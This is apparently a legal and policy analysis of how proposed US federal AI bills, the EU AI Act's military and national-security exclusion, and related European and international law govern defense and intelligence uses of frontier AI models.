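| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
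|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external deployment |

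Their comparison does not mention military or intelligence use. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the clearest evidence of how a federal law might handle such use. Trahan introduced the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte and others, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised version.

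The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no general exemption for defense or intelligence agencies or the companies that supply them. Under the bill, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party in interstate or foreign commerce, which on an ordinary reading includes selling it to the Pentagon. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, like California's, excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Auditors would therefore have had to consider whether someone might steal a government version of a model, but not whether the military's lawful use of it was too dangerous.

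The July bill handles secrecy better than California's law. If a developer supplied a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security, it could delay publishing its report until it deployed the model without those obligations. It would still have to send the report to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security by the time of the confidential deployment. An official outside the Pentagon would at least know that the version existed and what the developer had found when it assessed the risks. The public might never see the report on a model that never left the classified network.

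The bill would also have required developers to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. The largest developers would have had to hire a licensed verification organization to assess them at least every six months, with access to unredacted records. The organization's report would have had to describe any material limit on that access, so the under secretary would have learned if none of the organization's staff had the security clearance to examine a government version of a model.

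The secretary of commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could limit the order to particular users or purposes, such as stopping commercial sales but not a military deployment, or the reverse. The order would bind the developer and any person who knowingly acted in concert with the developer. It might not bind the Pentagon, because courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the government. A military unit that already had the model on its own servers might be able to keep using it after the developer had to stop supplying it.

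The bill would require that the congressional commerce and judiciary committees be notified of each emergency order within three days. It does not require notice to the armed services and intelligence committees, whose members can most easily find out whether troops rely on the suspended model.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the July bill's ban on new state rules was aimed at laws such as California's and New York's. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three later proposals would override stronger state laws, so a government version could be subject to both state and federal duties.

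The main control in the MONITOR Act, which Schiff was introducing on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, is that a model needs the regulator's approval before release. An intelligence agency could not receive a model without that approval if delivery to one agency counts as a release, but a government-only version would not need approval if only a public launch counts.

The SAFE AI Act would be harder to avoid, because it requires tests before internal as well as external deployment. A developer would normally use a government version internally, if only to test it, before delivering it. Government evaluators can also get security clearances more easily than most private auditors. But they would presumably look for dangers to the public, so a model could meet every federal safety standard and still be poor at reading satellite images. Most of the act's measures would take effect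 only after 18 months.

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In a military setting, this could conflict with an existing legal defense. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), federal law has protected military contractors from many design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. The defense may not fit general-purpose models well, because they rarely have precise specifications. The warning condition is still useful because it gives suppliers a reason to disclose faults, which NSPM-11 does not.

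### Whether developer rules can replace user rules

The case for relying on developers is partly practical. Developers know how they trained a model, can change it, and employ many more specialists than the Pentagon's understaffed AI office. One thorough evaluation before release could protect hundreds of agencies and companies that would otherwise repeat much of the same work. State attorneys general can also seek penalties from a developer that breaks the rules, but almost nobody can sue a military agency for skipping a test.

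Security is another argument for having developers test models before delivery. A developer can assess a model without learning which targets an agency is studying or which messages it has intercepted, so doing more of the testing before delivery reduces the number of outsiders who need access to secret work.

These are good reasons to have developer rules, but the rules work only for hazards that come from the model itself. The developer does not know that a database still lists a school as part of a naval base, or that a commander allows reviewers one minute for each target. It may not know that the agency has connected its model to a drone. The agency can also change the model's behavior after delivery by giving it new instructions, documents or tools, and no public report on the original model will reflect the change.

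A developer hoping for a military contract also has little reason to publish evidence that its model is unsuitable for military use, and none of the state laws requires it to look for such evidence. Penalties do not solve this problem, because a developer can comply fully with California's law without measuring any errors its model makes in military tasks.

Sen. Schiff's MONITOR Act would bind developers, while his separate Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, from June, would bind the Pentagon. According to his office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), the June bill would require a clear chain of command, a duty that only the military could carry out.

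## The military and national-security exclusion in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on both developers and users of AI systems. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, inferring employees' emotions at work. It also sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include much of the AI used in hiring, policing, border control and essential services. The company that develops such a system (the "provider") must manage the system's risks, check its data, document it, and make sure that it is suitably accurate and that people can oversee it. The organization that uses the system (the "deployer") has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and having trained people oversee it.

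The EU AI Act, including its bans and testing duties, does not apply to systems supplied or used only for military, defense or national-security purposes. The European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a national intelligence agency that tasks a private operator with running live facial recognition to gather intelligence. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

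### The wording of Article 2(3)

Article 2 of the EU AI Act sets out the exclusion in three parts. The first provides that the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security. The second excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The third excludes systems that are not supplied in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes, as when an American company analyzes satellite images in Virginia and sends coordinates to a European army.

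The exclusion in the second part applies "where and in so far" as an AI system is placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for the listed purposes. Placing a system on the market means first supplying it commercially in the EU, even free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it for its first use, which includes an agency starting to use software it wrote itself. Use covers everything afterwards. Because of the words "in so far", the exclusion can apply to one of these events and not another, so the Act can still partly apply to a product.

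"Exclusively" is the hardest word to apply. It could mean that the system must have no civilian purpose anywhere, or only that a particular sale or use must have none. The Act's explanatory notes, called recitals, suggest that a provider has to consider every purpose for which it offers the system, while a user has to consider only its own use. One civilian customer would therefore be enough to bring a provider's product under the Act.

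The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private company qualifies if it works for a military purpose, and a defense ministry does not qualify automatically. A ministry that uses AI to screen applicants for clerical jobs, for example, would probably have to follow the Act, because hiring is one of the Act's high-risk areas and choosing a payroll clerk looks like ordinary administration. The ministry could argue that staffing the armed forces is itself a defense purpose, but a 2021 Court of Justice judgment on a Slovenian soldier's working hours gives that argument limited support at best. The Court held that EU working-time rules can cover soldiers' routine duties, though not military operations. In the United States, the Pentagon's personnel office must similarly follow OMB's rules for AI on its unclassified network.

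The Act does not require anyone to certify that a use qualifies for the exclusion, or to record or report the decision. A regulator who doubted a claim of national security would have to ask for details that the state might refuse to disclose. Agencies outside the Act also don't need waivers from it, so there are none to count.

Under Article 2(3), an intelligence agency's use of an ordinary commercial chatbot falls outside the Act "with or without modification" of the product. The European Commission's summary, *Scope and objectives*, has added some confusion by describing the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed for" military, defense or national-security purposes. Article 2(3) does not mention design. If design were the test, the agency would have to comply, because nobody designed the chatbot only for spying.

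### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had a much shorter exclusion, which did not mention national security. The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, widened it.

| Text | Purposes excluded | Must the purpose be exclusive? | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Military | Yes | Not specified |
| Council position, 2022 | Military, defense, national security, and anything outside EU law | No | Any entity |
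| Parliament position, 2023 | Military | Yes | Not specified |
| Final Act, 2024 | Military, defense and national security | Yes | Any entity |

*First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a legal commentary in French, concludes that the final text clearly followed the Council's wish for a stronger exclusion. The Council got its way on the range of purposes and the inclusion of private companies, but not on the word "exclusively", which the final text kept from the Commission's version. Without that word, a company could have argued that any system with some military purpose was exempt.

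The 2021 wording was also looser in that it excluded systems "developed or used" exclusively for military purposes. Read literally, this would have kept a system developed for an army exempt even after the police began using it. The final article refers to supply and use but not development, so a system's military origin no longer exempts its later use.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, traces the exclusion to similar language in EU governments' 2021 position on the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on confidential communications that never took effect. The governments adopted that position a few months after two judgments limited their freedom to invoke national security.

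### The reasons in Recital 24

Recital 24 of the AI Act justifies the exclusion for both defense and national security by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains "the sole responsibility" of each member state. For defense, the recital adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. For national security, it also cites the agencies' operational needs and the national rules that already apply to them.

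The defense argument has some merit, because a European rule on autonomous weapons would not bind Russia or China, and armies that fight together in NATO need compatible standards. *First Analysis* also considers the exclusion justified because lethal autonomous weapons need international regulation. But the argument concerns who should write the rules, and governments have not agreed on a treaty for such weapons. The existing law of armed conflict sets no accuracy threshold for targeting software, so an army can be exempt from the Act without facing any comparable testing rule.

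The national-security argument for the exclusion depends on rules in each of the 27 EU member states, and outsiders often cannot check whether those rules exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exclusions comparable to the EU's across its sample. The study left out defense and national security, partly because governments often regulate AI in those areas through unpublished documents, whose absence from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence".

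Recital 24 also explains what happens when a system has several purposes or its purpose changes:

- If a provider offers a system for both excluded and civilian purposes, the provider must comply with the Act.
- Military and intelligence users may still use that system for excluded purposes without following the Act.
- If someone uses a military system for a civilian or police purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies, and the new user must make sure the system complies.
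- If an army adopts a civilian system for a military purpose, its use falls outside the Act.

A recital guides interpretation but cannot override an article. The recital's rules fit the article's words "in so far" well, so a court would probably follow them. The recital's opening sentence fits the article less well because it omits "exclusively", as the Council's draft did.

### Three cases

The table applies these rules to three hypothetical products.

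| Product | Supplier | User |
|---|---|---|
| Drone-targeting system sold only to armed forces | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| Chatbot sold to a defense ministry and a hospital | Must comply | Hospital inside; the ministry's defense uses outside |
| Military surveillance software that police later adopt | Outside the Act for the military sale | Police must ensure compliance |

The targeting system is the easiest case. Its manufacturer is a private company, but its only purpose is military, so neither the company nor the army has any duty under the Act, whether or not a soldier approves each attack. The EU has no equivalent of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 that would require every member state to test the system or put it through senior review. If the manufacturer also offers the image-recognition software to a coast guard for finding boats in distress, the software then has a civilian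 purpose, and the company must comply with whatever the Act requires for that purpose.

The chatbot's provider must comply because it has a civilian customer, the hospital. If the provider markets the chatbot for deciding which emergency patients doctors should see first, it is high-risk and needs a full risk-management process. If it only helps staff draft letters, the provider probably has few duties beyond transparency. The ministry may benefit from the hospital's protections, since a product that resists manipulation in an emergency room may also resist it in a headquarters. But nobody has to test whether the chatbot can summarize intercepted messages, and the ministry can rely on those summaries without an impact assessment.

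Vogiatzoglou expects companies that serve both civilian and defense customers to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Recital 24 does not require this, because a company can sell the compliant product to everyone. It would need a second version only if a defense ministry wanted something the Act forbids or if compliance made the product less useful for defense. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that building a separate system just to avoid the Act would be profitable. This is plausible when the customer is a small national agency, but less so when it is a large defense ministry that already pays for classified versions of commercial software.

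Surveillance software causes the most difficulty for the military exclusion. If an army buys a system that recognizes faces in drone footage and a police force later borrows it to find a robbery suspect, the Act applies from the first police use. Under the Commission's guidelines, the force must either make the system comply or verify, before using it, that it already does. If the force searches faces live in a public place, it must also meet the conditions for an exception to the Act's ban on that practice. These include a national law, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a judge or independent authority.

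The police are poorly placed to do this checking. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi argues that an assessment at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data or trained the model (Besliu, 2026, *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*). The training images may also be classified. Under the Act, a user that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can become its provider, which would make the police responsible for documenting software they did not write.

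The July 2026 amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* give such a new provider a little more help by specifying that the original provider must supply technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. It may also not apply to a company that sold its system only to an army, since the Act did not cover that sale. A police force would be safer using its contract to obtain the documents before accepting the software.

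### When police invoke national security

The police could try to avoid these duties by describing their purpose as national security. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, points out that the exclusion can cover the police because it depends on the purpose rather than the agency. It quotes journalists who warned that police forces with national-security concerns could use AI surveillance against climate protesters.

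Under the Commission's guidelines, the AI Act applies whenever the police use AI to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, or to protect public security. It also applies to the EU's police agency, Europol, and its border agency, Frontex. The guidelines take their definition of national security, which the Act excludes, from the Court of Justice. The Court has limited it to protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilize a country, such as terrorism, but not road safety or the organization of the courts.

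A routine protest march would not meet this definition. Terrorism is much harder to classify, because the Court gives it as an example of a threat to national security, while the Act expressly regulates police use of live facial recognition to prevent terrorist attacks. If an intelligence service and a police force search for the same suspected bomber at the same railway station, the police may need a judge's approval and the intelligence service may not. Because the two can share results, an agency that wanted to avoid the Act could ask the intelligence service to run the search, although using the results in a criminal investigation would weaken the claim that the purpose was exclusively national security.

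Vogiatzoglou notes that EU law defines public security and national security in similar terms, and that the Court distinguishes them mainly by how serious and specific the threat is. A judge reviewing a single past operation may be able to apply that distinction, but a company must decide whether to put its product through the Act's procedures before anyone knows what threats the product will be used against.

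### Whether the exclusion conflicts with EU case law

The main legal challenge relies on two judgments of October 6, 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British system that required telecommunications companies to give intelligence agencies bulk data about their customers' communications. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to retain such data. The governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because these were national-security measures.

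The Court disagreed, holding that a purpose of protecting national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable" by itself. Because the laws imposed duties on private companies, the companies' handling of the data fell under EU privacy rules. Only measures that a state carried out directly, without imposing such duties, fell outside those rules. The Court still gave national security considerable weight, allowing states to order general retention of data when they faced a genuine and serious threat, as long as the order was limited in time and open to independent review.

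Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) contradicts these judgments because it excludes private companies as well as governments. In this view, the case law ranks with the EU treaties and therefore prevails over the Act. If the Court agreed, the exclusion might cover little more than software that agencies build and run themselves, since nearly every frontier model comes from a private supplier.

There is a good argument against this conclusion. In 2020 the Court was interpreting a privacy directive for telecommunications companies, and governments wanted to set it aside on national-security grounds, whereas the AI Act limits its own scope. A ruling that states cannot escape an EU law by invoking national security does not oblige the EU to pass a law that covers national security. The companies in those cases were also compelled to act, while a contractor that analyzes images for an intelligence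 agency has agreed to do so.

Member states can also rely on Article 4(2) of the Treaty. If national security is their sole responsibility, they can carry it out through soldiers, civil servants or contractors, and hiring a company does not transfer that responsibility to the EU. Several governments relied on Article 4(2) in 2020 and lost, so the argument is unlikely to defeat EU rules that apply by their own terms. It is much stronger as a reason for the EU to choose not to regulate the field. The judgments show that the Treaty did not require the EU to exclude every private contractor, but not that it prohibited the EU from doing so.

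The Court's 2020 reasoning will probably affect the Act in narrower ways. The Court reads security exceptions strictly, so it could read "exclusively" literally and reject an agency's claim when a system also serves ordinary policing. It could also hold states to its definition of national security. Neither approach would require the Court to strike out any part of Article 2(3). Even if the challengers won completely, little might change for the drone-targeting system, because neither 2020 case concerned military operations.

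The Court does not appear to have ruled on the exclusion yet. A case would most likely start in a national court, brought by someone who learned that a contractor's AI had contributed to a decision against them, but people under secret surveillance seldom learn this. Until the Court rules, the Commission and national authorities have to enforce the limits of the exclusion, and Vogiatzoglou expects their approaches to differ. The scandal over Pegasus, spyware that some governments used against journalists and politicians, suggests that at least a few states will interpret national security broadly.

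### General-purpose models

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" but does not mention models. In the Act, a model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot with an interface and a search tool. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), with special rules for models already on the market. Providers must document how they built and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce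 the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models exceed.

It is fairly clear that a supplier selling the same model to companies and to a defense ministry owes the Act's model duties because of its commercial sales, and that a military contract does not cancel them. The ministry therefore gets a model that its developer has tested for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Like the tests under the American developer laws, these tests do not measure how often the model makes mistakes in a target list.

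It is less clear whether the model duties apply to a model that a company trains only for a ministry. The supplier could cite the first part of Article 2(3), which protects the states' powers over national security and is not limited to systems. It could add that the EU institutions inserted the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations and may have forgotten to adjust the exclusion. But two later paragraphs of Article 2, on research, refer to "AI systems or AI models", which suggests that the legislators mentioned models when they wanted to exclude them. The wording therefore favors applying the duties even to such a model, though a regulator might hesitate to rely on one omitted word to demand documents about a secret military model.

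Keeping a model off the public market does not by itself exempt it from the Act. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and then supplies that system or puts it into service. The exception for internal use applies only if the model is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights and does not pose systemic risk. A frontier model would fail the last condition. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies more generally that models they never release publicly may still fall under the Act.

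If a supplier gave a European intelligence service a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, the Act would not cover the agency's use of it. The supplier would still have to manage the model's systemic risk, including the risk of theft. A cautious supplier would include the version in its risk assessment and agree with the agency beforehand on what the supplier may tell the Commission.

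The Act's duties on model providers also do not govern what a ministry may do with a model. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, observes that a European company refusing a military use could rely only on its contract and would have no regulator to turn to. This is largely right, although EU defense procurement law might let the company challenge its exclusion from a tender. A state can set that law aside to protect its essential security interests.

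The Act may still influence those contracts indirectly. The Commission expects providers to prohibit the banned practices in their terms of use. If a supplier gives a defense ministry its standard terms, those terms may forbid the ministry from inferring its employees' emotions even where the Act does not. The ministry can ask the supplier to remove the clause, just as the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions.

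### What the 2026 amendments changed

The July 2026 amendments left the military and national-security exclusion unchanged, though they rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added one on overlaps with product-safety law. They also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The exclusion applies to these bans as it does to the older ones.

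High-risk systems for law enforcement, border control and hiring were supposed to comply from August 2, 2026, but the date is now December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A police force that adopts a military surveillance tool before then must respect the Act's bans, but most of the requirements on data, documentation and accuracy will not yet apply. Statewatch notes that the original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into compliance.

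### National law and human-rights law

When the Act does not apply, most of the remaining rules are national. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, told Besliu that military AI already has to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". An army will not normally accept a drone that has failed its airworthiness tests, for example. Countries differ in how far such standards cover a language model that advises a commander, and a ministry can usually change or waive its own standards without telling the public.

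All EU member states, but not the United States, are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Member states must therefore review a drone-targeting system before they use it, and a reviewer can hardly judge whether the system distinguishes soldiers from civilians without some evidence from tests. The treaty does not specify a test method, require states to publish their reviews or create a body to check them. States also disagree about whether software that only advises people counts as a means of warfare.

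Data-protection law also applies to some national-security work. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation excludes national-security activities, but the 2020 judgments limit how far states can use that exclusion when private companies handle the data. An internet provider that gives customer records to an intelligence agency's AI contractor must have a lawful basis for doing so. The law offers little protection when a military system, such as a model that identifies tanks, uses no personal data.

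The European Convention on Human Rights, which every EU member state has joined, has no general exclusion for national security. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights allowed bulk interception of communications in principle but required safeguards at every stage, including independent authorization, supervision and review afterwards, and found that Britain's former system fell short. The same reasoning could apply to an agency that uses a frontier model to search intercepted messages. A court would ask whether the law limited the searches and whether anyone independent oversaw them. It would be less likely to ask for the model's error rate, unless an error had harmed the person who brought the case.

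### Conditions on European defense money

The EU does set some conditions when it funds military research. The 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund bars support for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people. It makes an exception for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. Applicants must also assess the ethics of their proposals, and the Commission screens these assessments before it signs a funding agreement.

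This funding condition is one of the few binding EU rules that directly address AI in weapons, and it is stricter on its subject than Directive 3000.09, which permits such weapons after senior review. But a member state can use its national budget to pay for a weapon the fund will not support. The condition also concerns strikes against people, so it has little bearing on a system that attacks only vehicles, and it does not apply to advisory software that leaves the decision to an officer.

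Besliu describes two projects that the fund supports. The German company HENSOLDT takes part in FaRADAI, an €18 million project to develop AI that can adapt in military settings with little data. The Spanish company Indra leads EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the response to cyber incidents on military networks. Both companies also develop technology with civilian uses, and Besliu could not establish what controls keep data and tools from moving between their military and civilian work.

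The EU stops tracking the results when a project ends. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is an instrument for research and development and "does not go further than that". Besliu contrasts this with the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, which is responsible for AI from development through deployment. In practice the difference is smaller, because that office is short of staff for this work. European governments can adopt shared technical standards for the systems they buy, but each makes the final decision.

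### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a separate organization of 46 countries that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires governments to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies when it does not. Like the AI Act, it leaves out national security and defense, but it deals with them in separate provisions.

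A country does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national-security interests, "with the understanding" that these activities respect international law, including human rights, and the country's democratic institutions. The treaty excludes national defense from its scope without a similar condition.

| | AI Act | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Outside the Act if the purpose is exclusive | Countries may leave it out, but must respect human rights and democratic institutions |
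| Defense | Outside the Act if the purpose is exclusive | Outside the treaty, with no condition |
| Systems with mixed purposes | Recital 24 divides them by supply and use | No detailed rules |

An intelligence agency that used AI to pick people for surveillance could therefore ignore the treaty's detailed provisions, but its government would still have accepted that the program must respect human rights. The treaty includes no such condition for an army's targeting system. Vogiatzoglou finds the national-security provision hard to justify because the older human-rights convention has no equivalent. The provision's human-rights condition adds few new duties, because the countries concerned already had to respect human rights. It may be most useful in argument, because a government that has signed the treaty cannot easily claim that national security places its AI entirely outside human-rights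 law.
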